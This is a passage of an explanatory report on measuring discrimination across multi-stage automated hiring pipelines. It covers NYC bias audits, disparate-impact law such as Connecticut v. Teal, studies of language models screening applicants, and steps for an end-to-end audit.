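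Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to the models that had assessed them and any that had assessed other applicants to the same jobs. This set averaged 145 models per person, compared with an average of 1.23 that had actually assessed each person. Someone applying at random within their set would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

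84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position. The study does not report systemic rejection by race, so it does not show whether Black applicants, who faced more adverse impact at individual positions, were also more likely to be rejected everywhere.

### The audits that employers publish

Both studies depended on private records. The main public evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish an annual bias audit.

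Few employers have published bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and similar public pages, and the study collected 18 audit reports, 13 of them unique. A missing report does not prove a violation, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software.

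Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, though the study also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which doesn't quite match. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of those audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

These two findings are compatible because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. The 13 unique reports had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at least one by chance. Most of the low ratios in the larger collection followed no clear pattern. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group did worse than a White group, and in the rest the groups varied. None of the low ratios came from comparing only women and men.

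The published audits may also overrepresent favourable results. The law does not require an employer to meet the four-fifths rule, but publishing a low ratio could help someone sue. Wright and colleagues cite interviews from a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), in which auditors said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Wright and colleagues also identified an employer that had removed a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the software in New York.

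Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, some applicants had not given their race or sex. The researchers calculated how far this could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom passed, and x applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true pass rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

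The lower limit is the ratio if all the unidentified people belong to the group and failed, and the upper limit is the ratio if they all belong to it and passed. Suppose 50 of 100 known Black applicants passed, White applicants passed at a rate of 55%, and 50 people did not state their race. The reported ratio is 0.91, but the limits are 0.61 and 1.21.

By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unidentified applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers assumed the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unidentified applicants passed, which the software's records should show.

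Many audits also measured something other than the employer's own hiring:

- **Invented data.** About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applications. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would produce similar results for every group however biased the software was.
- **Other employers' data.** The law allows auditors to combine data from several employers and jobs. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. Audits of the vendor HireVue's software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analysis.
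- **Unknown jobs.** In 62% of the audits, the researchers struggled to identify which jobs the software was used for. Nobody can check these audits for the kind of disparity that appeared at individual pymetrics positions.
- **An unrealistic cut-off.** For software that gives scores, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median, but an employer may accept only the top few. The published ratio may then be too favourable, since the same gap in scores produces a lower ratio at a stricter cut-off.

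City inspectors have not made up for these weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, including all those with apparent duplicates.

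### Few studies cover more than one gate

Very few studies follow the same applicants through several stages of a deployed hiring system. *Applied and Filtered* describes itself as the first independent end-to-end audit of a semi-automated hiring system, but its record of the last stage is incomplete. The pymetrics study covers many employers but only one stage, and each New York audit examines one tool.

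Parasurama and Ipeirotis offer the closest comparison, with records from technology firms that run from screening to job offer. But they used them to simulate balanced shortlists, not to test whether the firms' screening was fair. They also mention that LinkedIn changed its ranking software to show recruiters a more balanced mix of women and men. LinkedIn's own analyses did not establish whether this affected whom recruiters contacted or invited to interview.

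Zhao and Wei found similar gaps in their review of AI recruitment research, updated to September 2026. None of the 40 works they coded tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together, though they chose the works as examples, not as a representative sample.

One reason for the shortage is that different organisations hold the data for different gates. In Barcelona, TalentClue controls the search, the employment service has the shortlists, and the employers know whom they interviewed and hired. An auditor would need the cooperation of all three to calculate every stage ratio.

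## Whether the law tests each gate or the whole process

In system B, women passed the résumé screen at 0.70 times the men's rate but received offers at 0.84 times the men's rate. The employer might defend the screen by pointing to the final result. The US Supreme Court rejected a defence of this kind in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), so American law addresses the kind of disparity found in system B. It is much less effective against system A, where the disparity at each gate looks acceptable but the cumulative disparity does not.

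### Connecticut v. Teal

Four Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the job permanently, they first had to pass a written test. All four failed, and the state did not consider them any further.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | – |
| Passed the test | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
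| Promoted, out of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Whole process | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.70 |

The state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to narrow the gap, because Black candidates had scored 6.7 points lower on average. The four employees sued in April 1979. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the people who had passed. It considered their past performance, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. The appeals court said the state had also applied an affirmative-action programme, though the state disputed this. The state argued that the final result, or "bottom line", was a complete defence.

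The Supreme Court disagreed, by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, which forbids employers to classify employees in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race. The 22 Black candidates who failed the test had lost their chance to compete, and promoting other Black candidates did not give it back. Brennan cited a 1971 case in which the Court had not excused an employer's refusal to hire women with preschool children, even though women held 75% to 80% of the jobs in question.

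The Court did not rule that the test was unlawful. Connecticut could still try to show that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the dissenters, argued that claims of this kind depend on group statistics, so if employees can use their group's results at one gate, the employer should be able to answer with the group's results for the whole process. He also warned that employers might drop tests or adopt quotas to avoid the cost of proving that each test was related to the job.

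Powell's logic is sound if the law only protects groups. But in Connecticut, the second gate did not help the people eliminated at the first. If Black candidates had passed the test at the White candidates' rate, about 38 would have gone through instead of 26, so the gap kept roughly 12 people from reaching the second gate.

Powell's most practical warning was that employers could stop using the test as a pass/fail barrier and make the score one factor in a single decision. He thought only the final decisions would then count, even under the majority's reasoning. With the same 46 promotions, Connecticut could have promoted 6 Black candidates instead of 11 and still satisfied the four-fifths rule. A software vendor can easily make the same change by replacing a cut-off with a weighted score.

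### The bottom line in the Uniform Guidelines

In 1978, the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Section 4C explains when to apply it to the whole process and when to apply it to a part:

1. The employer first checks the total selection process for a job.
2. If the total has an adverse impact, the employer should check each component.
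3. If the total has none, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to check the components, and will not usually take enforcement action over one of them.

The third step has two exceptions. The agencies may still act if a component helps to continue job assignments that resulted from earlier discrimination. They may also act if courts or agencies have generally found that kind of requirement unrelated to similar jobs. The examples in the Guidelines are height and weight requirements and rules against hiring people with arrest records.

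Employers and employee representatives had disagreed about this provision from the start. According to the agencies' preamble in the Federal Register (1978), employers argued that there is no violation if the whole process has no adverse impact, even if one component does. Employee representatives argued that such a component could still be a violation.

Connecticut asked the Supreme Court to defer to the Guidelines, but the Court found nothing in them that helped the state. Section 4C describes how the agencies use their discretion, and the agencies had said that it did not settle the underlying legal question. The two rules are therefore compatible. The EEOC would probably have taken no action against system B, because its total ratio is 0.84, but a woman rejected by its screen could still sue.

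### Five gates with a ratio of 0.90

A pipeline with a ratio of 0.90 at each of five gates has a total ratio of 0.59. Under section 4C, this total should lead the employer to check each gate, but every gate passes the four-fifths rule. The Guidelines ask employers to document a procedure's validity only when both that procedure and the total process have an adverse impact. An employer that relied on the four-fifths rule alone could therefore find a serious disparity and conclude that no gate needed a justification.

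The Guidelines do allow smaller gaps to count as adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Whether this helps depends on the number of applicants. Suppose each gate passes 50% of the men and 45% of the women who reach it. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, about 31 men and 18 women get through all five gates. Only the gap at the first gate is statistically significant, and the gap across the whole process falls just short (z ≈ 1.8). With 10,000 of each, the gaps at the first four gates and across the whole process are all statistically significant. A large employer is therefore much more exposed to a finding of adverse impact than a small one with the same pass rates.

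In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to require plaintiffs to show that "each particular challenged employment practice causes a disparate impact" (*Unlawful employment practices*, 1995). But if the parts of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the process as one practice. Paetzold and Willborn's *Deconstructing Disparate Impact* shows that causation is harder to prove when an employer screens people with two or more practices.

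The exception fits a manager who weighs everything at once and keeps no notes, and it may fit some software, such as a model that combines many signals into one score. But a pipeline that logs who passed each gate is easy to separate, so an employer that keeps good records and has small gaps at five gates could be harder to challenge than one that keeps poor records. The Guidelines partly correct for this by letting the agencies infer that a process has an adverse impact if the employer has not kept the required data and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest.

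### Federal enforcement since April 2025

These rules matter less if nobody enforces them. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how existing disparate impact law might apply to AI selection tools. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has since given up such cases as well, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

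In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies, went further. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), it concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to take race into account. It set out three conditions for a lawful claim:

- The employer only has to show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Tests and background checks are presumed to be related to the job.
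- The person suing must prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, and not some other practice of the same employer.
- That person must also identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer and has less impact.

Under this reading, the employees in *Teal* could still bring their claim, but they would probably lose, because a written test would be presumed valid. Someone challenging five gates at 0.90 each would have to find a cause and a better alternative for every gate.

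National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims, and that other agencies could still apply their versions of the Guidelines if the EEOC withdraws its own as planned. The Labor Department's version was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-June 2026. *Teal* interprets Title VII itself, so it doesn't depend on the Guidelines.

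Even so, federal agencies are now unlikely to investigate a disparity that no one intended. In October 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Arrest records are one of the few gates that section 4C singles out for separate checks.

The EEOC also voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, notes that the public would then have less information about who holds top jobs. The reports can show that a group is scarce, which is often the first reason to examine the gates, but they can't show which gate causes a disparity because they count only current workers.

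*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that traditional civil rights law is still one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated screening. Charlotte Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying that law to hiring software. She judges any screen by whether it measures what the job requires. Because this test applies to one gate at a time, five gates could each pass it while their small gaps between groups multiplied.

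### Rules written for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates the automated tool. *Applied and Filtered* points out that the law does not require an employer to assess the rest of the hiring process. If five tools each have an impact ratio of 0.90, the employer can publish five audits that all look acceptable. If people make the decisions at two of the gates, nobody has to audit those gates.

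The result also depends on where one tool ends and the next begins. Sharma and Molamohammadi find this boundary unclear when a system combines a résumé parser, a matching algorithm, a ranking and a cut-off. An auditor who treated all of them as one tool could report their combined effect. But the law places every duty on employers, and vendors may cite trade secrets and refuse to take part, so an employer may be unable to get the data for a combined audit.

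The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for recruitment and screening as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, document their data and monitor the systems after sale. Employers that use them will have to ensure human oversight, monitor outcomes and tell applicants about the screening. In May 2026, the EU agreed to postpone these duties until 2 December 2027.

The Act's requirements apply to individual AI systems, so five vendors could each monitor a small gap in their own product. The employer's duty to monitor outcomes is more likely to reveal the total gap, if the employer follows applicants from start to finish. Europe has no equivalent of the four-fifths threshold, so a ratio of 0.59 would not automatically count as a failure, but it could support a claim of indirect discrimination under the EU's equality laws.

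According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers and the employers that use their systems to document impact assessments and to notify the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering discriminatory outcomes. A total of 0.59 could count as such an outcome, but the Act doesn't define what information an assessment needs. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the Act's starting date as June 2026. Colorado had already postponed it once, so employers should check which version and date now apply.

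California and Illinois have extended their ordinary discrimination laws to software. California's regulations on automated decision systems in employment, which took effect in October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a dispute. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring or promotion, and requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. Neither state requires a bias audit or sets a minimum ratio. A claimant might argue that the combined effect of several tools is unlawful, but would need records covering all of them.

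| Rule | What it examines | Five gates at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | The total first, then the components | Total of 0.59 fails, but every gate passes the four-fifths rule |
| Title VII lawsuit | Each challenged practice, unless the steps are inseparable | Possible with enough applicants, or if a court treats the steps as one |
| Local Law 144 | Each automated tool | Probably missed, unless the audit treats the tools as one |
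| EU AI Act | Each high-risk system and its outcomes in use | Depends on how the employer monitors outcomes |
| Colorado | Discriminatory outcomes of AI systems | Possible, but the assessment is loosely defined |
| California and Illinois | Discriminatory use or effect of software | Possible in a dispute, but no audit would reveal it in advance |

None of these rules reliably detects the pipeline and also requires someone to correct it.

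### The case for gates and the case for totals

The main argument for testing each gate is Brennan's, that a person rejected by a faulty test is no better off because someone else of the same race or sex gets the job. Testing each gate also lets an employer find the cause of a disparity. An employer can't tell from a total of 0.72 whether to replace the résumé screen or retrain the interviewers, and a court cannot ask an employer to justify a practice that nobody has identified.

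Testing each gate also discourages employers from leaving a bad test in place and compensating for it later. In the United States, Title VII has limited such compensation since 1991 by prohibiting employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. A shortlist that uses a lower test cut-off for women than for men could break this rule, but Connecticut's lower pass mark would not have, because it applied to everyone.

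The argument for testing the whole process is that applicants care whether they get the job. Unlike a single gate's ratio, the overall ratio doesn't depend on who passed the earlier gates. It is also harder to manipulate, because it stays the same however an employer divides the process into steps.

Critics have warned of quotas under both approaches. Powell thought that employers would adopt quotas if courts tested each gate. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the Supreme Court made the same prediction in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) about judging employers by the make-up of their workforce. That case compared stocks, namely the racial make-up of two groups of workers at salmon canneries. An end-to-end ratio based on actual applicants is better evidence, although it still doesn't identify a cause.

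The best legal test would use both the overall ratio and the ratio at each gate. If the overall ratio were low, the employer would have to examine every gate, including those above 0.80, and look for changes that reduce the combined gap. If one gate had a significant gap, the employer would have to justify it even if the overall ratio looked fair. *Teal* already provides the second rule. Section 4C comes close to the first, but it applies the four-fifths threshold to each component, so an employer can stop looking when several small gaps have added up to a large one.

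## Where the comparison with human careers fails

Auditors calculate an impact ratio the same way for university appointments and for résumé screens. But a low ratio can have different causes in the two settings, and auditors of automated systems have different ways of finding them.

### Choice, pressure and rejection

People leave careers by choice, under pressure or because an institution turned them down, and researchers need surveys to tell these reasons apart, as with the professors who felt pushed out of their jobs. An automated gate records its rejections, so the auditor knows which applications it ended. But applicants also withdraw, sometimes in much larger numbers than the gate rejects.

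*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied applicants for a junior software job on the recruitment platform micro1. The platform invited 25,536 of them to a 30–40 minute interview with an AI system, and 19,133 did not complete it. Recruiters could still have shortlisted these people but in practice didn't consider them. Women were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. Since only a quarter of those invited completed the interview, that is an impact ratio of roughly 0.95. An audit that started from the interview scores would miss this gap because it would exclude the three-quarters who dropped out.

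The gate itself can influence these withdrawals. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on recorded interviews, in which applicants submit their answers online without meeting an interviewer. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, the experiment covered about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, and requiring a recorded interview with AI assessment reduced the number who continued by about 53%. The effect was concentrated among women and the best-qualified applicants. In an earlier draft, *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology*, a live video interview deterred only 9%.

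The direction of the gender gap is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, women completed applications more often when the assessor was AI rather than a person, and survey answers suggested that they expected human assessors to be biased.

Nor did most of the micro1 dropouts seem to have found something better. Aka and colleagues checked the LinkedIn profiles of 3,641 applicants five months later. About 16% of those who had skipped the interview reported a new job, compared with 22% of those who had completed it. (People who skip interviews may also be slower to update their profiles.)

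An employer may therefore be partly responsible for its applicants' withdrawals. It can test this by randomly assigning applicants to different versions of a gate and comparing how many withdraw, which nobody can do with academic careers.

### Leaving as failure

Borger (2025), in *Rewriting the story of women in STEMM, one narrative at a time*, argues that the leaky pipeline metaphor implies women leak out passively because of individual weakness, and so obscures the institutional barriers they face. The historian of science Patricia Fara has a physics degree but has not worked in a laboratory since graduating. She rejects the metaphor's implication that this makes her one of the pipeline's failures.

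MacPherson, Chaffee and colleagues (2024), in *Pipeline Schmipeline*, add that the metaphor makes people from under-represented groups responsible for persisting, when institutions could remove some of the obstacles. They surveyed 358 young people who had taken part in a science research programme. They asked who was still in science and also measured "flourishing", which includes having supportive relationships and a sense of purpose. They would rather prepare students to flourish in science than insist that students stay in a hostile field.

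Counting flows doesn't require any of these views. A gate's impact ratio is the same whether the people who left were unlucky, badly treated or glad to go. Counting also doesn't require treating them as passive, because a resignation is as easy to record as a rejection.

Someone still has to choose where the pipeline ends, and this determines who counts as having left. In *Beyond the “STEM Pipeline”*, Skrentny and Lewis (2021) used a national survey of American graduates to compare two definitions of a STEM worker, one based on job title and the other on whether the job required STEM expertise. The second gave a very different picture of who had left, although large gaps remained for women and African Americans. People with STEM degrees who worked in other fields seemed well prepared for their jobs but dissatisfied with them, so neither "failure" nor "free choice" describes them well.

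The endpoint is less controversial in hiring, because applicants have said which job they want. The auditor still has to choose between counting offers and counting people who start work. If women turn down more offers than men, perhaps because the pay is lower, only the count of people who start work will show it.

### Many routes or one

The pipeline metaphor also misdescribes how people reach a scientific career. Cannady and colleagues dispute two of its assumptions, that such a career requires a fixed series of steps and that completing those steps is enough. They used a national study that followed American students who were in eighth grade in 1988. According to Inside Higher Ed, they checked whether students had been interested in STEM during secondary school and had taken courses such as calculus. They report that nearly half of the people who became scientists or engineers did not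 follow the path the metaphor implies.

The mismatch also varied by field. According to a summary by UNT Libraries (2014), people who went into computing or the life sciences were twice as likely to have lacked both early signs as those who went into physical science, mathematics or engineering. Cannady and colleagues propose replacing the pipeline with several "pathways".

Later studies found people entering STEM as well as leaving it. *In and out of the STEM pipeline* (2019) followed Danish students with an interest in STEM from 18 months before they finished upper-secondary school until three years afterwards. Only 22% expressed the same interest throughout, and students moved in both directions.

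*Reconceptualizing college STEM pathways* (2026), by Hal Salzman, Daniel Douglas and Khudodod Khudododov, used surveys of two cohorts of American college students. A third of those who planned to major in STEM graduated in something else, yet more students graduated in STEM than had planned to. Just under 20% of STEM graduates had started in another major. Students who kept to their plan to major in STEM could make up at most two-thirds of STEM graduates, which means that many others must have started without a declared major.

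When people can enter at later stages, dividing the number of people at one stage by the number at the stage before does not give a reliable pass rate. For the STEM students, it would give a rate above 100%, even though a third of them had left.

Most hiring software avoids this problem by enforcing a fixed order, such as opening an assessment only to people who passed the screen. But referrals and recruiters' searches can bring people in at later stages. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and a screen passes 400 women and 500 men. A recruiter's search then finds another 100 women, who go straight to the assessment. The assessment now has 500 women and 500 men, so comparing these totals gives a ratio of 1.00, even though the screen passed women at 0.80 times the rate of men. The auditor can prevent this error by checking that everyone counted at a gate passed the one before, and by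 analysing late entrants separately.

### Decades or days

Careers last long enough that people at different stages can belong to different generations. Among the American science doctorates that Miller and Wai studied, 7% were awarded more than 20 years after the bachelor's degree. A hiring pipeline can finish in days, so demographic inertia matters much less, and an auditor can soon observe a complete cohort. But the gate may change before the audit is finished.

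*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants. The applicants in each pair had identical qualifications, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone screen.

| Model | Released | Gap in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
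| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant gap |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so it may not represent its generation. The differences between individual models are better established, and they can mislead an audit. If an employer screened half of a year's applicants with GPT-3.5-turbo and the other half with Llama-3.1-8B, the gap for the whole year could be only about 0.4 points, even though the two halves had larger gaps in opposite directions.

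An auditor should group applicants by the software version that evaluated them as well as by when they applied. If someone applies just before an update, the old model may screen them and the new one may assess them, so the auditor needs to know which version made each decision. Changing a prompt or cut-off can affect decisions as much as changing the model, so those changes need new version numbers too.

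### Skills and files

People learn between the stages of a career. Skrentny and Lewis found that STEM workers commonly still learn technical skills nearly forty years after graduation. A person who misses an early job or promotion may therefore be less skilled by the next one, which is why Bohren and colleagues distinguish lost experience from biased records. When all the gates fall within the same week, applicants have no time to fall behind, and the second gate normally uses the résumé they submitted at the first. If equally qualified women and men pass the second gate at different rates, the auditor can rule out skills lost since the first gate and examine the gate itself, the records it uses and who reached it.

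Those records can change even when the applicant's qualifications don't. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, had language models summarise résumés that differed only in details such as signs of the applicant's race or gender. Changing the signs of race produced meaningful differences between summaries more often than changing the signs of gender did. A recruiter who reads only the summaries may unknowingly treat applicants with otherwise identical résumés differently.

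Software can also add new information. About 21% of the people who completed micro1's interview had listed at least one required skill on their résumé that the AI then rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether applicants had shown a skill. In a separate experiment, Aka and colleagues gave some recruiters the interview reports and others only the résumés and a résumé score. Of the people shortlisted using the reports, 46% passed a final interview with a manager who didn't know how they had been shortlisted, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without the reports. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, and the experiment had only 140 finalists, but the result suggests that the reports contained useful information.

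An auditor who has only the original résumés can't tell whether a later gate was biased or responded to something new in the file, so the employer has to keep a copy of the file as it stood at each gate.

### Shared errors

Two hiring committees may have opposite biases that largely cancel out. Stages of an AI system that share a model or training data are more likely to favour the same group, and their disparities then compound.

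Gates can also make the same mistakes about particular people, which has a different effect. Suppose each gate wrongly rejects 20% of capable applicants:

| | Mistakes are independent | Both gates make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants who pass two gates in a row | 64% | 80% |
| Capable applicants whom two separate employers both reject | 4% | 20% |

An applicant has to pass every gate in a pipeline but needs an offer from only one employer. Within a pipeline, a second gate that repeats the first one's mistakes does no further damage unless it also sets a higher cut-off. Its impact ratio will be close to 1, but this doesn't show that it provided an independent check. When several employers make the same mistakes, however, applicants lose their second chances, as may have happened to some of the people whom every pymetrics client rejected.

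*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured this kind of agreement in ten language models from different companies. Each model chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, both before and after "post-training", the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. The share of candidates whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after post-training. It ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age, mainly because post-training had made most of the models less favourable to older candidates.

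Some of this agreement is reasonable, because post-training also made the models better at choosing the candidate whose skills and experience fitted the job, and accurate models should often agree. The models were also small enough to run on a single chip, so larger commercial ones may behave differently. Even so, the study suggests that buying each gate from a different vendor doesn't guarantee independent judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models tend to make the same mistakes.

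Adding a person may not help either. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models used for HR advice, cites an experiment in which people chose candidates after seeing recommendations from a racially biased AI. They picked the AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI advice chose equally across groups. A recruiter's decision is therefore a poor test of the software's score if the recruiter saw that score first. The auditor needs to know which gates share a model, data or earlier scores, and whether people decided before or after seeing the software's score.

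### What an auditor can rerun

A researcher can send matched applications to many employers, but can't make a tenure committee forget a candidate and decide again with a different name on the file. An auditor can run a *replay* of an automated gate, putting recorded or altered cases through it again to see what it would have decided.

A replay shows how often the name changes the outcome, as well as the difference in pass rates. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,396 of Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs, or 5.8%. It said yes only to the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs, and only to the one with the Black name in 443. The difference between these two counts, divided by all the pairs, is the 2.12-point gap in pass rates. The gap understates how often the name changed the outcome, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Career statistics can't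 identify these changes, because nobody observes the same person's career under another name.

Gao and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers repeatable, but many systems are partly random, so a single replay may reflect chance. Bone and colleagues ran each comparison 20 times and gave the tested candidate first position in half of the runs, because models can favour whichever candidate appears first.

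Replays also have limits that depend on the gate. An auditor can send a recorded interview to micro1's scoring system again, but can't repeat the interview itself, because the AI chooses follow-up questions based on the applicant's answers. Vendors may also restrict access. Aka and colleagues could not see micro1's prompts or how it combined its ratings, even though two of them were affiliated with the company. If a vendor has retired the model that made a decision, the auditor may have only its recorded output.

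### Screening and promotion

These differences are largest for one-off screening and much smaller for systems that help to promote existing employees.

| | Academic career | AI-assisted promotion | One-off AI screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits | Resignation, rejection, retirement | Resignation, rejection, retirement | Rejection, withdrawal |
| Routes | Many | Internal moves and outside hires | Usually one fixed order |
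| Time between gates | Years | Months or years | Minutes to weeks |
| Skills between gates | Grow with opportunity | Grow with opportunity | Barely change |
| Judges | Often different committees | Often the same managers, records and software | Often the same software or scores |
| Replay | Not possible | Automated steps only | Automated steps only |

Some managers already use AI throughout this process. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports that about 65% of the managers it surveyed use AI at work. Most of these managers used it to manage their teams, including 94% for development plans, 91% for assessing performance and 77% for deciding promotions. Resume Builder sells résumé software, and its questions may not have distinguished managers who asked a chatbot for advice from those who relied on a dedicated system. According to HR Dive,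 more than one in five managers who use AI to lead said they frequently let it make final decisions without human input. HR Dive also reports that the internet company GoDaddy uses "promotion flagging" to identify employees to consider for promotion. This could help people who don't put themselves forward, but anyone the software overlooks may lose a chance at promotion without knowing it.

When the same tools influence training, ratings and promotion, an early disparity can become a real difference in skill. Suppose a company's software recommends 60% of men and 40% of equally able women for a training programme, and the company follows its recommendations. A year later, the company promotes 30% of the people who took the training and 10% of those who didn't, regardless of gender. Overall, it promotes 22% of the men and 18% of the women, so the women's promotion rate is 0.82 times the men's.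 An auditor who reran the promotion decisions with each employee's gender changed would find nothing wrong, because people with the training really are better qualified. The auditor has to examine who got the training, even though nobody needs it to stay at the company.

Methods from career research, such as following cohorts for years and comparing resignations among people at the same career stage, are therefore most useful here. But the software will change much faster than the workforce. An employee who joins in 2026 and becomes a candidate for promotion in 2030 may have ratings from several models. To find out which model caused a gap, the employer will need records of each year's inputs and ratings, and ideally the models themselves.

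## How to audit a multi-stage system from end to end

The procedure below has eight steps. The auditor defines the entry pool, logs every gate for one cohort, calculates the impact ratios, divides the total gap among the gates, measures the uncertainty, adjusts for quality, tests the causes and chooses where to intervene. The example throughout is an invented employer with four gates: a résumé screen, an online assessment, a recorded interview that software scores, and a final interview with a manager. Groups A and B each have 5,000 applicants, of whom 60 in group A and 39 in group B get offers.

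### Define who entered

Completed applications are the easiest starting point, but they leave out people who never saw the advertisement or abandoned the form. If the employer's website logs everyone who opens the form, the auditor can start there. For earlier losses, the auditor can only compare applicants with an outside population. *Applied and Filtered* did this in Barcelona, where women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 47.6% of the labour force. In real estate and architecture, however, their share of candidates was 26 percentage points below their share of the sector's workers. A gap like this may reflect exclusion or lack of interest, so it is a reason to investigate further but shouldn't be included in the product of stage ratios.

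Each person should count once in the pool, however many times they applied. Aka and colleagues received 36,838 applications for one job and removed everyone who had applied more than once, which left 34,493 people. Using each person's first application would also work, and would keep repeat applicants in the pool. The jobs in the pool should be similar, since combining different jobs can hide a disparity, as it did at pymetrics.

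### Log every gate

Each applicant needs an ID that stays the same from the first gate to the last. For each gate, the log should record:

- whether the person reached it, and whether they passed, failed or withdrew
- the date, the software version and the cut-off
- any score or summary that the gate received from an earlier one
- whether a person overrode the software.

The log has to include the people whom a gate rejected. Otherwise nobody can calculate a pass rate, as with the searches in Barcelona.

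Often no single company holds all the information an end-to-end audit needs. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe employers that can't inspect their vendors' software, vendors that don't know how employers have configured it, and platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed that hold applicant data but have no duty to share it. Vendors may also delete old versions of their models. Employers can best solve this before they sign a contract, when they can still require each vendor to keep logs and give an auditor access.

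The auditor can calculate ratios without seeing the vendors' algorithms. Each vendor can supply a list of IDs with results, dates and version numbers, and the auditor can match the IDs to a separate file of demographic data that no vendor sees.

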